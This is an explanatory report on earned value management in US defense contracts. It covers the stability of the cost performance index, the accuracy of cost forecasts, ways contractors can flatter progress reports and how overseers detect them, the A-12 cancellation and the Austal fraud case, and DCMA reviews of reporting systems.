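The contractor also has to report a best case, a worst case and a most likely case. If the most likely case is $108 million and the worst case is $115 million, even the worst case requires an efficiency of 0.92. The contractor therefore hasn't considered the possibility that the work will continue as it has so far.

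Asking early matters because the required efficiency rises each month that performance stays the same. Suppose the contractor keeps working at 0.80 and keeps forecasting $108 million. When it has earned $60 million, it will have spent $75 million and will need an efficiency of 1.21. When it has earned $80 million, it will have spent $100 million and will need 2.5. By then the forecast would no longer be credible, but the buyer could save little by changing or canceling the work.

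### What the report leaves out

The report doesn't measure the quality of the finished work unless the completion criteria include a test of quality. Suppose the software package counts as complete when the programmers deliver the code. It earns the full $1 million even if the code later fails half its tests. The cost of fixing it may then appear as an overrun in testing, months after the programmers made the mistakes. If the package had to pass the tests before it earned full credit, the report would have shown the programming as late.

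According to GAO, experts advise including predictable repairs in the baseline as a separate work package. This makes the budget more realistic, but the buyer still has to inspect the product to find out whether it works.

The report also doesn't show whether the contractor is building the right thing. Suppose the Air Force learns halfway through that its aircraft will need a longer-range radar. Until someone changes the contract, the contractor earns full credit for the old design. It could finish on time and within budget, with both indices at 1.00, and deliver a radar that the Air Force can't use.

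Finally, every index measures performance against the baseline, so an unrealistic baseline distorts them all. A contractor may base its budgets on the cost it negotiated with the government or on its own internal goals. If it padded the negotiated cost, it can waste money and still have a cost index above 1.00. If it bid too low to win the work, even a competent team will have a poor index from the start. The radar contractor's 0.80 could mean that it worked inefficiently under a sound plan, or that it worked well and the job should have had a budget of $125 million.

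The schedule can be unrealistic too. NASA committed to a first flight of its Space Launch System rocket by November 2018, but its contractors' baselines assumed the rocket would be ready in December 2017. GAO found that the earned value reports measured progress only against the earlier date, so they gave little insight into whether NASA would meet its commitment.

The government's program manager and the contractor are supposed to examine the baseline together in an integrated baseline review before they rely on the reports. They check that the baseline covers all the authorized work and that its budgets and schedule are realistic. If the index is 0.80 a year later, the buyer should return to that review, and to any independent cost estimate from the time, to see whether $100 million was ever a realistic budget for the radar.

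## Testing the contractor's forecast of final cost

The radar contractor's $108 million forecast depends on a sharp improvement in efficiency. To challenge the forecast, an overseer needs to know how often contracts recover from a poor start. Since about 1990, researchers have looked for the answer in the records of finished defense contracts.

Many handbooks and training guides give a stronger version of a rule than the studies behind it support. They say that once a contract is 20 percent complete, its cumulative CPI, which covers all the work to date, will change by no more than 0.10 and will usually get worse. If this were reliable, an overseer would know early that a struggling contract was unlikely to recover.

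### What a change of 0.10 costs

The CPI forecast of final cost equals the budget divided by the CPI. On a $100 million budget, a CPI of 0.90 gives a forecast of $111 million, and a CPI of 0.80 gives $125 million. Under the rule, a CPI that falls from 0.90 to 0.80 counts as stable, even though the expected overrun more than doubles, from $11 million to $25 million.

The index could also rise to 1.00, so even if the rule had no exceptions, a contract with a CPI of 0.90 at 20 percent complete could have a final cost anywhere from $100 million to $125 million. A fall of 0.10 adds more to the forecast on a contract that is already doing badly, such as $24 million when the index drops from 0.70 to 0.60.

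### Where the rule came from

Before 1990, managers commonly assumed that the CPI settled at 50 percent complete, though nobody had published a study of it. Christensen and Payne tested this in 1992 with 26 cost reports from seven military aircraft programs. *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts* (Petter, Ritschel and White, 2015) explains the two definitions of stability they used. Under the range definition, a contract is stable from a given point if its highest and lowest CPI from then on differ by less than 0.20. Under the interval definition, the CPI must stay within 10 percent of its value at that point. The contracts met the range definition from 20 percent complete, but they did not all meet the interval definition until 50 percent, so by the stricter test the first study supported only the older assumption.

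Christensen and Heise, in *Cost Performance Index Stability* (1993), applied the range definition to 155 contracts from 44 programs, for products ranging from torpedoes to satellites. At 20 percent complete, 134 of the contracts, or 86 percent, were stable. Among the other 21, one contract's CPI moved by 0.43. At 50 percent complete, all but two contracts were stable.

They wrote that the CPI was stable from the 20 percent point "with a 95 percent confidence interval". That interval is for the average range, which was 0.115, give or take 0.012. It does not mean that 95 percent of contracts were stable, or show how far the CPI of a single contract may move.

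Later work stated the claim more strongly. Christensen and Templin (2002), in *EAC Evaluation Methods*, wrote that the range had been below 0.20 for every contract in the 1993 study, and that people usually took this to mean a change of no more than 0.10 in either direction. But a range of 0.20 allows larger changes. If a CPI falls from 0.95 at 20 percent complete to 0.80 at the end, its range is only 0.15, so the contract counts as stable even though the forecast for a $100 million budget has risen from $105 million to $125 million.

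Christensen and Templin then tested the 0.10 version on 240 contracts. Between 20 percent complete and the end, the CPI changed by an average of 0.085 on contracts that finished by the end of 1991, 0.117 on those under way at that date, and 0.067 on those that started later. They accepted the rule because the first and last averages were significantly below 0.10. But many contracts can exceed 0.10 even when the average doesn't, especially when results vary widely. In the oldest group, the standard deviation was as large as the average.

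Christensen and Templin also found that the CPI usually fell. The average fell from 0.996 to 0.951 on the oldest contracts and from 0.990 to 0.896 on those under way at the end of 1991. On the newest contracts it fell only from 0.977 to 0.964, a drop that could be due to chance. They suggested that reforms had improved cost performance. Another possible explanation is that the newest group left out the slowest programs, because a contract that started after 1991 had to be nearly finished by about 2001 to be included.

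### How much of the stability is arithmetic

Christensen and Heise acknowledged that the CPI settles largely because it is cumulative, so each new month counts for less as the record grows. Mosaic Projects' *The CPI Stability Myth* adds that finished work packages, which can no longer change, make up a growing share of the total.

Suppose a contract has a CPI of 0.90. The table shows how inefficient the remaining work would have to be for the final CPI to fall to 0.80.

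| Percent complete | Efficiency on the remaining work |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.72 |
| 80 | 0.55 |

At 80 percent complete, the contractor could get as little as 55 cents of work from each remaining dollar before the CPI moved by 0.10, so a steady index means little at that stage. At 20 percent complete, a modest decline in work per dollar would move the index that far. Arithmetic therefore explains much of the stability late in a contract and less of it early on. The range definition also gets easier to meet over time, because the range from 50 percent onward can't be wider than the range from 20 percent onward.

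An analyst can see how the work is going now by calculating the CPI for only the last three or six months. Christensen and Heise found that these figures swung widely. After contracts were 50 percent complete, the three-month CPI was stable on only 6 percent of them and the six-month CPI on 32 percent. The work was erratic even where the cumulative CPI hardly moved.

### Newer contracts and other kinds of projects

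Petter and colleagues compared the definitions on 209 contracts from the Department of Defense's largest programs between 1987 and 2012. At 20 percent complete, 83 percent of the contracts met the range definition, which is close to the 1993 result. But only 56 percent had a CPI that was within 0.10 of its final value at that point and at every later checkpoint. The share of contracts passing this test did not reach four in five until 55 percent complete, or nine in ten until 75 percent complete.

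An overseer needs the stricter test because an overseer has to know how far today's CPI will be from the final one. Nobody can apply the range definition to a contract in progress, because it depends on the CPI's highest and lowest values, which aren't known until the contract ends.

These results also leave out many of the most troubled contracts. A contractor that has overrun badly may adopt a new baseline that exceeds the budget for the authorized work, which can erase the overrun from the cumulative figures. Petter and colleagues started with 822 contracts and excluded the 165 on which this had happened. They also point out that nobody can predict which contracts will get a new baseline. An overseer looking at a contract that is 20 percent complete therefore can't tell whether the 56 percent figure applies to it.

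All of these samples came from one department. Henderson and Zwikael (2008), as summarized by Petter and colleagues, found that the CPI of small construction and technology projects in Britain, Israel and Australia often didn't settle until the projects were more than 80 percent complete. Clayson, Thal and White (2018), in *Cost performance index stability*, studied 136 environmental clean-up projects for a US federal agency. The median project's CPI settled at 41 percent complete, but the middle half of the projects spanned 56 percentage points.

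Project size is one likely reason for the difference. A large weapons contract has thousands of work packages, so a few bad ones hardly affect the total, while on a small project one bad package can shift the index. The 20 percent rule is therefore a poor guide to small projects unless their own records support it.

### How close the forecasts came

Other researchers have compared forecasts directly with final costs. Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues report in *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts* (2025) that Christensen found in 1996 that the CPI forecast came within 10 percent of the final cost at about the halfway point. The forecast using both the cost and schedule indices was that close from the start.

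*Revisiting reliability of estimates at completion for department of defense contracts* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2019) began with 451 modern contracts and found that this early accuracy had disappeared. The CPI forecast and the forecast with both indices now gave similar results, which suggests that contractors were reporting schedule indices close to 1. The CPI forecast came within 10 percent of final cost when contracts were about 55 percent complete, and the forecast with both indices did so at about 50 percent. Forecasts were less accurate on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts and on contracts whose reports divided the work into only a few large parts.

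In *An Analysis of the Estimate at Complete for Department of Defense Contracts*, the thesis behind that article, Kim (2018) offers two explanations for forecasts that stayed too low for most of a contract's life. The reported CPIs may have been too high, or contractors may have recorded a large share of their costs near the end. An overseer would check the first by inspecting the work and the second by looking for bills not yet entered in the accounts.

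The final cost of a long development is even harder to forecast. Vuu and colleagues analyzed 27 development efforts that lasted at least five years, and the forecasts didn't come within 10 percent of the final cost until the work was about 70 percent complete. Including the schedule index didn't help, even when they measured delay in time instead of dollars. The 70 percent figure comes from an average of the 27 efforts, in which forecasts that were too high can offset ones that were too low, so a single program's forecast may be further off at that stage, when the buyer has already paid for most of the work.

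### What contractors and officials predicted

Contractors and the government program offices that manage each purchase ought to forecast better than these formulas, because they have more information about the remaining work.

In *Cost overrun optimism*, Christensen (1994) compared contractors' forecasts of final cost with the outcomes of 64 completed contracts from 1971 to 1991. The contracts finished 18 percent over budget on average, ranging from 3 percent under to 109 percent over. From 10 percent complete onward, the average overrun that contractors predicted was smaller than the final overrun, and even smaller than the overrun they already had. The program offices were somewhat less optimistic, but their average prediction was also below the current overrun. The pattern was much the same for fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts, for development and production, and in all three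 military services.

One part of Christensen's method exaggerates the optimism early in a contract, because it measures the current overrun as a share of the work finished so far but the predicted overrun as a share of the whole budget. Suppose a contractor has overrun by $2 million on $20 million of work, which is 10 percent, and predicts a final overrun of $5 million on $100 million, which is 5 percent. The contractor still expects to overrun by about 4 percent on the remaining work, not to recover any money. Comparing the forecasts with final overruns avoids this problem, and they were still too low. However, Christensen did not choose the contracts at random, so the 18 percent may not be typical.

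Program managers have to defend their budgets, so a high forecast can hurt them as much as it hurts the contractor. The program offices' optimism matters because a buyer might expect its own officials to correct the contractor's forecast. When the program office and the contractor both forecast low costs, the forecasts don't show whether either believed them.

Ten years later, the forecasts looked better. Christensen's *Is the Cumulative SCI-Based EAC an Upper Bound to the Final Cost* (2004) compared four forecasts with the final costs of 120 contracts from 1992 to 2003. A minus sign in the table means the average forecast was too low.

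| Forecast | 20% complete | 50% complete | 70% complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI alone | −21.1% | −10.5% | −3.2% |
| Cost and schedule indices | −18.1% | −8.2% | −2.1% |
| Contractor | −16.4% | −5.8% | +0.8% |
| Program office | −16.3% | −2.8% | +2.6% |

Contractors and program offices were now forecasting higher final costs than the formulas gave, but when the work was 20 percent complete their forecasts were still far too low. For a contract that ended up costing $100 million, the contractor's forecast at that point averaged about $84 million. The program offices did no better until later in the work.

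Some of the data look wrong. At 20 percent complete, the lowest contractor and program office forecasts were exactly 100 percent below the final cost. Only a forecast of zero can be that low, so these were probably missing entries. The median errors, which a few bad entries hardly affect, were about −11 percent for contractors and program offices and −18 percent for the CPI forecast. The contractors' forecasts varied more than the CPI forecasts did. The root-mean-square error, which combines the average error and the spread, was roughly 32 percent for both contractor and CPI forecasts at this stage, so the contractors' extra knowledge reduced the bias but did not make a single forecast much more reliable.

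Christensen took the results as a sign that officials were no longer suppressing bad news. But the Department had also begun requiring program managers to justify any forecast below the CPI forecast once a contract was 15 percent complete. A manager could avoid having to do so by choosing a figure just above the CPI forecast, without learning anything new about the work. Forecasts chosen this way would look more realistic than the CPI forecast but could still be too low, as the forecasts in this sample were.

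### The CPI forecast as a floor

The rule about justifying low forecasts treats the CPI forecast as a floor, meaning that the final cost is unlikely to be lower. Some evidence supports this. In Christensen and Heise's sample, the CPI trended downward on 126 of the 155 contracts, or 81 percent. Christensen also describes a 1982 study by Haydon and Reither of 21 Navy contracts, in which the CPI forecast was more accurate than the contractor's in 79 percent of the cases where the contractor's was lower.

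Christensen and Rees, in *Is the CPI-Based EAC a Lower Bound to the Final Cost* (2002), tested this lower bound on 52 contracts that started after 1991. The CPI forecast was on average 10.7 percent below the final cost at 20 percent complete and 4.7 percent below it at 50 percent. They judged it a reasonable lower bound at both stages. At 70 percent complete, it was slightly above the final cost on average, so it was no longer a lower bound.

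Even if the CPI forecast is a floor for final cost on average, many contracts can still finish below it. Neither Christensen nor Christensen and Rees counted how many did, but their averages and spreads allow a rough estimate if the errors follow a bell curve. By this estimate, the final cost was below the forecast made at 20 percent complete on about 32 percent of the 52 contracts, rising to 38 percent for forecasts made at 50 percent complete and 51 percent at 70 percent complete. For the 120 contracts in the later study, the figures are about 19, 28 and 40 percent.

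Two features of the data distort these estimates in opposite directions. Both studies took the cost in the last available report as the final cost, even if the contract was only a little more than 80 percent complete. Some contracts therefore seem to have cost less than forecast only because they weren't finished. The amount of work can also grow after the forecast, which raises the final cost and makes the floor look more reliable than it is.

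The CPI forecast at 20 percent complete was 10.7 percent too low. Most of that gap probably came from growth in the budgeted work, either because the buyer added tasks or because managers moved reserve money into the baseline. The 52 contracts appear to be the same ones as in Christensen and Templin's newest group, because the two papers list the same number of contracts for each service, phase and contract type. The contracts' average CPI fell from 0.977 to 0.964, which would raise a forecast by only a little over 1 percent.

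This weakens the case for the floor. If the work had stayed the same, only a fall in the CPI could have pushed the final cost above the forecast. By the same bell-curve estimate, though, the CPI rose on about 44 percent of these contracts. Changes in the work may also make the contractors' forecasts in the 2004 comparison look more optimistic than they were. The 1994 study has less of this problem because Christensen measured overruns against the budget for all the authorized work.

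In the 2004 results, the forecast that uses both indices was also too low on average at every stage, which doesn't support some experts' practice of treating it as a ceiling. An overseer who uses the two formulas as the ends of a range should expect many final costs to exceed the top of that range, at least for forecasts made in the first half of a contract.

### Challenging a forecast

Suppose a contract has a $100 million budget and a CPI of 0.90, and the contractor forecasts a final cost of $104 million. Dividing the budget by the CPI gives a forecast of $111 million. An overseer can challenge the contractor's lower figure in five steps, but the confidence each step deserves depends on how far the work has progressed.

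1. **Check what has happened to the budget.** The overseer should list every change to the baseline and separate added work, released reserve and any new baseline that erased an overrun. If there was one, the overseer should add the erased overrun back before calculating the CPI. This step is reliable at any stage because it depends on records, and it matters most late in a contract, when a new baseline can hide years of overruns.

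2. **Ask what will make the remaining work cheaper.** At 20 percent complete, the contractor has spent about $22 million and needs an efficiency of 0.98 on the rest to finish at $104 million. The gap justifies a question but not a rejection, because many contracts have beaten the CPI forecast from that point. At 70 percent complete, it has spent about $78 million and needs an efficiency of 1.14. The overseer can then reject the forecast with much more confidence unless the contractor can point to specific savings.

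3. **Compare the last six months with the whole record.** Early on, the comparison adds little, because six months may be most of the record. Later it can reveal a decline that the cumulative CPI hides. If the contract is 70 percent complete and the remaining work goes at 0.70 instead of 0.90, the final cost will be about $121 million. Six-month figures swing too much to serve as a forecast by themselves, but a sharp drop is a good reason to ask which tasks went wrong.

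4. **Add a margin based on finished contracts.** If the CPI forecast is too low by the averages in the 2002 and 2004 studies, the final cost will be between $124 million and $141 million at 20 percent complete, and between $111 million and $115 million at 70 percent. The early range deserves little confidence, because individual contracts missed by very different amounts. It also allows for work that the buyer may add, so it is better for planning the buyer's budget than for accusing the contractor of optimism. For a long development, the overseer should keep a wide margin until at least 70 percent complete.

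5. **Get an estimate from people who don't depend on the program.** Abba (2026), in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, a former Pentagon analyst, recalls that his office routinely reviewed the data on large contracts and gave senior managers its own forecasts. Early in a contract, such an estimate is imprecise, but the buyer can still act on it. Late in a contract, the estimators can be more confident if they go through the unfinished tasks one by one and ask subcontractors for bills that the contractor hasn't yet recorded.

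## Finding out whether reported progress has been managed

The forecasts in the previous section depend on the contractor's own earned value and cost figures, which a contractor that wants to hide trouble can adjust. The CPI rises if the contractor claims more credit, gives finished work a larger budget or records less cost. Each of these also happens for honest reasons, so an unusual pattern justifies a question but doesn't prove cheating.

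### Seven ways to flatter a report

Before work starts, a contractor can set up favorable early reports by assigning too much of the budget to early tasks. Suppose each half of a $100 million contract will really cost $55 million. With a budget of $50 million for each half, the CPI is 0.91 throughout. If the contractor instead budgets $60 million for the first half and $40 million for the second, the CPI at the end of the first half is 1.09, and the forecast total cost is $92 million instead of $110 million. The CPI for the second half alone is then 0.73. Early tasks finish under budget and later ones overrun. Estimators who understood the later work less well could produce the same pattern honestly, so an overseer should compare the early budgets with the cost of similar tasks on other contracts.

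Managers can also claim too much progress on unfinished tasks. Suppose tasks with a budget of $10 million are 60 percent done and have cost $7.5 million. If the managers report 80 percent, the CPI is 1.07 instead of 0.80. But the remaining work will cost $5 million and can earn only $2 million more, so its CPI will be 0.40. The data will show tasks that reach 80 or 90 percent quickly and stay there while costs continue to rise. A difficult final test can produce the same pattern, and the overseer may have to inspect the work to tell the difference.

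A contractor can hide an overrun by moving budget from future work. Suppose the radar's antenna cost $5 million against a budget of $4 million. The contractor moves $1 million from the $6 million testing budget to the antenna, which then appears to be on budget. The total budget is the same, but the testers have $5 million for $6 million of work. The log of baseline changes will show a budget increase for a task that was finished or nearly finished. The transfer is legitimate if the antenna team did some of the testing early, but then the description of that work should have moved with the money.

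A new baseline can remove the whole overrun from a contractor's reports. If the radar contractor has earned $40 million and spent $50 million, it can replan the contract, raise the budget for the finished work to $50 million, and bring its CPI from 0.80 to 1.00. If it also budgets $65 million for the remaining work, which will cost $75 million at the old efficiency, the CPI will fall again and the contractor will soon want another reset. Christensen and Rees found that 33 of 207 completed contracts, or 16 percent, had a baseline above the budget for the authorized work. A single reset may be sensible, because managers can't use a plan that is badly out of date. Several resets on one contract are harder to excuse, and the overseer should keep measuring against the original baseline.

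A contractor can use the management reserve to hide smaller overruns. Suppose this month's tasks earned $10 million and cost $12 million. If the contractor adds $2 million of reserve to the tasks' budgets, the tasks earn $12 million and the overrun disappears. The overseer would see withdrawals that match recent overruns, and a reserve that runs down too fast. If $5 million of a $7 million reserve is gone when the contract is 40 percent complete, only $2 million is left for the other 60 percent. The early work may have had more surprises, but the contractor should be able to name the new task that each withdrawal paid for.

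The contractor can also record less cost than the work incurred. If engineers charge $3 million of radar work to another contract, the radar's recorded cost falls from $50 million to $47 million, its CPI rises from 0.80 to 0.85, and the forecast drops from $125 million to $117.5 million. The signs are more people working on the radar than are charging their time to it, and transfers between accounts just before a report is due. Accountants also make transfers to correct mistakes, and a late invoice can lower the recorded cost for a month or two. Deliberate mischarging does more harm if the other contract is cost-reimbursement, because the government then repays a cost that the contractor may have been responsible for.

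Finally, the contractor can report its performance accurately but refuse to change its EAC. If the radar's CPI stays at 0.80, the overrun will reach $15 million by the time the contractor has earned $60 million, while the report still forecasts a final overrun of $8 million. Christensen considers an EAC that never changes on a multiyear project suspicious. But contractors only have to make a comprehensive new estimate once a year, so an honest EAC may stay flat for eleven months and then jump. An EAC that stays flat through two annual estimates while the overrun grows is harder to explain.

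### The A-12

In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers. The first flight was due in June 1990. The contract had a target cost of $3.98 billion and a ceiling price of $4.78 billion, and the firms would have to pay anything above the ceiling. The program was so secret that Abba's office at the Pentagon could not see its cost reports.

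The reports showed serious trouble. By April 1990 the contractors should have completed $2.08 billion of work. They had completed $1.49 billion and spent $1.95 billion, an overrun of $459 million with the work 37 percent complete. Yet they forecast a final overrun of $354 million, less than the overrun they already had. Their CPI of 0.76 implied a final cost of $5.3 billion, and Christensen calculates a forecast of $6.6 billion using the cost and schedule indices together.

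Debbie D'Angelo, the Navy's lead cost analyst on the program, had seen the problem a year earlier. A teaching case from IMA, an association of management accountants, reconstructs what she told the program's manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld. The table combines figures from the case with later ones from the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) and from GAO. Some forecasters gave only the amount over the ceiling, so their totals are approximate.

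| Date | Who made or reported the forecast | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1989 | Navy analyst | $4.58 billion, or about $5 billion at worst |
| February 1989 | Program manager | $4.12 billion |
| May 1989 | Program manager | $4.42 billion |
| July 1989 | Navy analyst | About $5 billion |
| August 1989 | Program manager | $4.42 billion |
| October 1989 | Comptroller's staff | About $5.3 billion |
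| March 1990 | Pentagon cost analyst | About $5.8 billion |
| April 1990 | Contractors | $4.4 billion |
| At cancellation | Contractors | $5.4 billion |
| At cancellation | Navy | $7.5 billion |

D'Angelo's office made it easier for Elberfeld to choose a low figure. Its written reports gave only the forecast based on the cumulative CPI, which was the lowest she could provide, although she also gave him higher forecasts that she thought were more accurate. Her supervisor told the Navy's inquiry that the office reported the lowest figure to give the program manager the most flexibility in representing his program. Elberfeld said he had other information that led him to expect better performance.

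Several people could have passed on the higher forecasts. In October 1989 the comptroller's staff drafted a budget decision that put the program $500 million over its ceiling, but the comptroller's office withdrew it after the Secretary of the Navy and John Betti, the Department's acquisition chief, disagreed. When the Secretary of Defense ordered a review of four major aircraft programs that December, an analyst on the review asked D'Angelo whether she had estimates other than the official ones. According to IMA, D'Angelo said yes but had been told to provide only the official figures. She didn't offer the others, and the analyst didn't ask to see them.

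On March 26, 1990, Abba's office finally got access to the data. His supervisor, Gary Christle, compared the contractors' monthly reports with records from earlier aircraft programs at the same stage. Within about a day, he concluded that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion.

Betti heard Christle's forecast on April 4 but thought Christle was too new to the program to outweigh the Navy's forecasts. On April 13 he called the contractors. McDonnell Douglas said it would stay within the ceiling. According to the Navy's inquiry, General Dynamics' chief executive said the same, though he later told investigators he had thought the cost might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million. According to Abba, the chief executive mentioned this risk to Betti at the time. Betti reported the contractors' views to Secretary of Defense Richard Cheney but left out Christle's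 forecast. Cheney had heard the $1 billion figure at a briefing, but nobody there emphasized it. On April 26 he told Congress that the program appeared "reasonably well-handled" and would stay within its ceiling.

The contractors told Elberfeld on May 4 that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), Elberfeld wanted to brief the Navy's acquisition chief but kept quiet after Rear Admiral John Calvert told him not to bring his notes to a meeting about buying the first production aircraft. On May 31 the Navy ordered six aircraft for $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors announced that they would miss the first flight date, fail to meet some of the specifications and overrun the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

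By December the Navy expected development to cost $7.5 billion. The contractors' CPI had fallen to 0.71, and the Navy assumed they would do the remaining work at 0.44. Cheney complained that nobody could tell him the final cost, and the Navy canceled the contract on January 7, 1991. The contractors sued, and the case didn't settle until 2014. Betti resigned, the Navy disciplined two admirals, and Elberfeld lost a promotion. Congressional investigators found that D'Angelo and the comptroller's analyst, who had both given warnings, received lower performance ratings.

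### Where the optimism entered

The Navy's inquiry, led by Chester Paul Beach, found that the contractors' reporting systems were excellent and that analysts had read the trends correctly, but that managers had not relied on the results. The low figures came from the contractors' forecasts and from officials who preferred those forecasts to their own analysts' work. The secretary never got a proper explanation of the existing monthly reports, so more detailed ones would not have helped.

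The performance data were good enough to reveal the overrun, but they may have understated its size. GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992) records that the Navy accepted a major design review in December 1989 although the contractors had not finished the work. Beach found that the Navy had also approved three contract items before they were complete, which made it look as though the program had passed milestones it had only postponed. If the reported earned value included such unfinished work, the true CPI was even lower than 0.76.

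Beach thought Betti had acted appropriately, since he had asked the responsible officials about the cost and they had reassured him. But the Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that Betti should have made the Navy or the contractors show what was wrong with Christle's data or method. The Inspector General has the better argument, because Betti had a specific calculation and the contractors answered it only with general assurances.

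The cancellation led to the rule that program managers must justify any forecast below the CPI forecast. According to Christensen, the office that analyzes the costs must also explain any estimate of its own that is below the CPI forecast.

Under this rule, anyone who adopted the contractors' figure in April 1990 would have had to explain a gap of about $900 million. The rule would have been less effective in August 1989, when IMA reports that Elberfeld used the lowest estimate available to him. If that estimate was the CPI forecast, he would have had nothing to justify, even though his analyst expected a higher cost. An overseer should therefore ask for the analyst's best judgement as well as the calculated forecast.

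### Evidence of deliberate manipulation

Parts of the A-12 case look like something worse than optimism. McDonnell Douglas prepared an estimate dated April 5, 1990, that put the cost above the ceiling. Eight days later, the company told Betti that the cost would stay below the ceiling. The contradiction isn't conclusive, because a company may prepare several estimates and its executives may not believe the highest.

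The contractors also had a financial reason to keep their official forecast low. The government was paying them 80 percent of their allowable costs as the work went on, but it had to reduce these payments once the EAC exceeded the ceiling. When officials finally applied this rule in September 1990, they cut the payments by about 10 percent. DCAA found that the contractors had left higher estimates out of earlier payment requests and had received $227 million too much. It referred the matter to criminal investigators, whose investigation was still open when the Inspector General reported. The Navy recovered the $227 million through later payments.

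The two firms had equal shares in the contract but reported different results to their shareholders. For the quarter ending in June 1990, General Dynamics reported a loss of $450 million on the program, while McDonnell Douglas reported none. McDonnell Douglas assumed that it would cut costs and win claims it hadn't yet filed against the government. The Department of Defense Inspector General found the projected savings vague and unsupported. But McDonnell Douglas had told investors that the contract could become unprofitable if the cuts failed, so this is better evidence that its forecast was unreasonable than that it hid the risk.

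The clearest case of deliberate manipulation is that of Austal USA, a shipbuilder that pleaded guilty in 2024 to securities fraud and to obstructing a Defense Contract Audit Agency audit of its finances, and agreed to pay $24 million, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Shipbuilder Pleads Guilty to Financial Accounting Fraud Scheme*. WorkBoat's *Austal pleads guilty, agrees to $24 million to settle fraud charges* quotes prosecutors as saying that from about 2013 to July 2016 the company "artificially suppressed" its estimates at completion (EACs) for several of the Navy's Littoral Combat Ships.

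A low EAC can make a loss-making contract look profitable. In a simplified example, a company will receive $400 million for a ship and has spent $190 million on it. If its EAC is $380 million, it expects a $20 million profit, and because it has spent half the expected cost, it records half of that profit, or $10 million. If an accurate EAC would be $420 million, the company should expect a $20 million loss and would normally have to record all of it at once. Lowering the EAC by $40 million therefore improves the reported result by $30 million, with no change in the work or the money spent.

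Austal's plea proves that a defense contractor spent years deliberately falsifying its forecasts, but not that it claimed credit for unfinished work or gave the Navy false earned value reports. The Justice Department named investors, lenders and the company's auditors as the victims, according to ABC News' *US Navy shipbuilder Austal USA agrees to pay $24 million*. The department also indicted three men over the same forecasts, but the company's plea doesn't establish that any of them is guilty.

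Other official findings are mostly about weak oversight and bad incentives. After the A-12 overpayments, GAO's *Defense Contracting* (1992) found that the contracting officers it reviewed had not routinely used the most timely signs of cost overruns. Under those conditions, a contractor could be overpaid without hiding anything.

GAO has also argued that it is unreasonable to expect a program's sponsors to give objective estimates that could get the program canceled, and that blaming any one participant misses the point. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) attributes chronic underestimates to a bias that is often unintentional. These explanations fit the Christensen studies, in which contractors and program offices were both too optimistic on average. They also fit Elberfeld, who, according to Beach, repeatedly warned his superiors about major challenges while reporting low costs.

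But the same averages would appear if some contractors were lying and others were sincere. Prosecutions can't show how many lie either, because they require proof of what people knew, and a careful manipulator could give an innocent explanation for each of the seven techniques. Strong evidence shows that forecasts are biased and that officials sometimes suppress bad news, and there is proof that people in at least one company deliberately falsified forecasts. There is much less evidence that contractors commonly falsify the earned value data itself.

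An overseer should therefore spend the most effort on forecasts and on how they reach decision-makers. It helps to ask the contractor and the program office for every estimate of final cost they prepared in the past year, including drafts and rejected estimates, with the date and author of each. In the A-12 case, this request would have covered D'Angelo's higher forecasts and the estimate that McDonnell Douglas prepared on April 5.

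## Reviewing the reporting system and reviewing the numbers

DCMA oversees earned value reporting across the whole defense industry. It does much of this by reviewing each contractor's earned value management system, the procedures and software behind the monthly reports. DCMA's approval of a system shows the buyer that the contractor can produce sound data. A given month's figures may still be wrong, because people can enter false progress or a hopeful forecast into a good system.

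### The standard

DCMA judges systems against an industry standard, EIA-748. *Planning Ahead for the EIA-748 Standard for EVMS Revision E* (2025, since updated), by the consulting firm Humphreys & Associates, reports that the current version, Revision E, came out in February 2026 and has 27 guidelines, down from 32. A contractors' trade association writes the standard, and government officials helped decide on the new guidelines. The Department publishes a guide to interpreting them, last updated in June 2026, which reviewers follow.

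The guidelines cover how a contractor organizes the work, plans and budgets it, measures progress and cost, analyzes the results, and controls changes to the plan. They mostly regulate the contractor's methods. In the older wording, which DoD lists in full, a contractor must identify the products, milestones or other indicators it will use to measure progress, but the contractor chooses them.

Revision E mostly merges and reorders the old guidelines. It drops four and adds two, one of which explicitly requires the contractor to measure progress and calculate earned value. A smaller change, which may matter more to someone reading the reports, requires the contractor to enter an estimate when the actual cost of some work isn't available yet. Suppose a contractor reports earned value of $45 million and costs of $50 million, for a CPI of 0.90. If the $45 million includes delivered parts for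 which the supplier hasn't yet sent a $5 million bill, the true cost is $55 million and the true CPI is 0.82.

### Which contracts need a system

The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 34* sets the current requirements, which took effect on February 1, 2026.

| Contract | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Cost or incentive, $100 million or more | The system must comply, and DCMA must have determined that it does |
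| Cost or incentive, $50 million to $100 million | The system must comply, but the rule requires no formal determination |
| Cost or incentive, below $50 million | Optional, depending on the risk |
| Firm-fixed-price, any value | Discouraged, and officials need a waiver to apply it |
| Primarily for software | Exempt |

The lower threshold used to be $20 million, and an overseer who looks up the regulation may still find that figure because the new rules are temporary departures from the published text. In May, *234.201 Policy* (2026), part of the Department's supplement to the purchasing rules (DFARS), still listed thresholds of $20 million and $50 million. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026) explains that formal rulemaking is to follow.

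On contracts worth between $50 million and $100 million, the buyer may be relying on the contractor's word that its system complies. The Department raised the threshold for formal reviews to $100 million in 2015, and DCMA then told contractors that it would not monitor systems on defense contracts below that value, according to Humphreys & Associates. The buyer on a smaller contract still benefits if the contractor uses a system that DCMA reviewed for a larger one.

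### How a review works

Reviewers start by comparing the contractor's system description, the document that lays out its procedures, with the guidelines. They then check whether the contractor's staff follow it. On the radar contract, the description might allow credit for a software module only after it passes its tests. A reviewer would ask the software manager how she credited last month's modules, then look at the test records, the schedule and the time charges. If she credited modules when the programmers said they were finished, the written procedure meets the guidelines but the contractor isn't following it.

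For each failure, the reviewers issue a corrective action request, which they grade by seriousness. They can also return between full reviews. DCMA's *EVMS Center Business Practice 5* (2023) describes a focused assessment that the agency carries out when a program manager or someone else reports a problem with an approved system.

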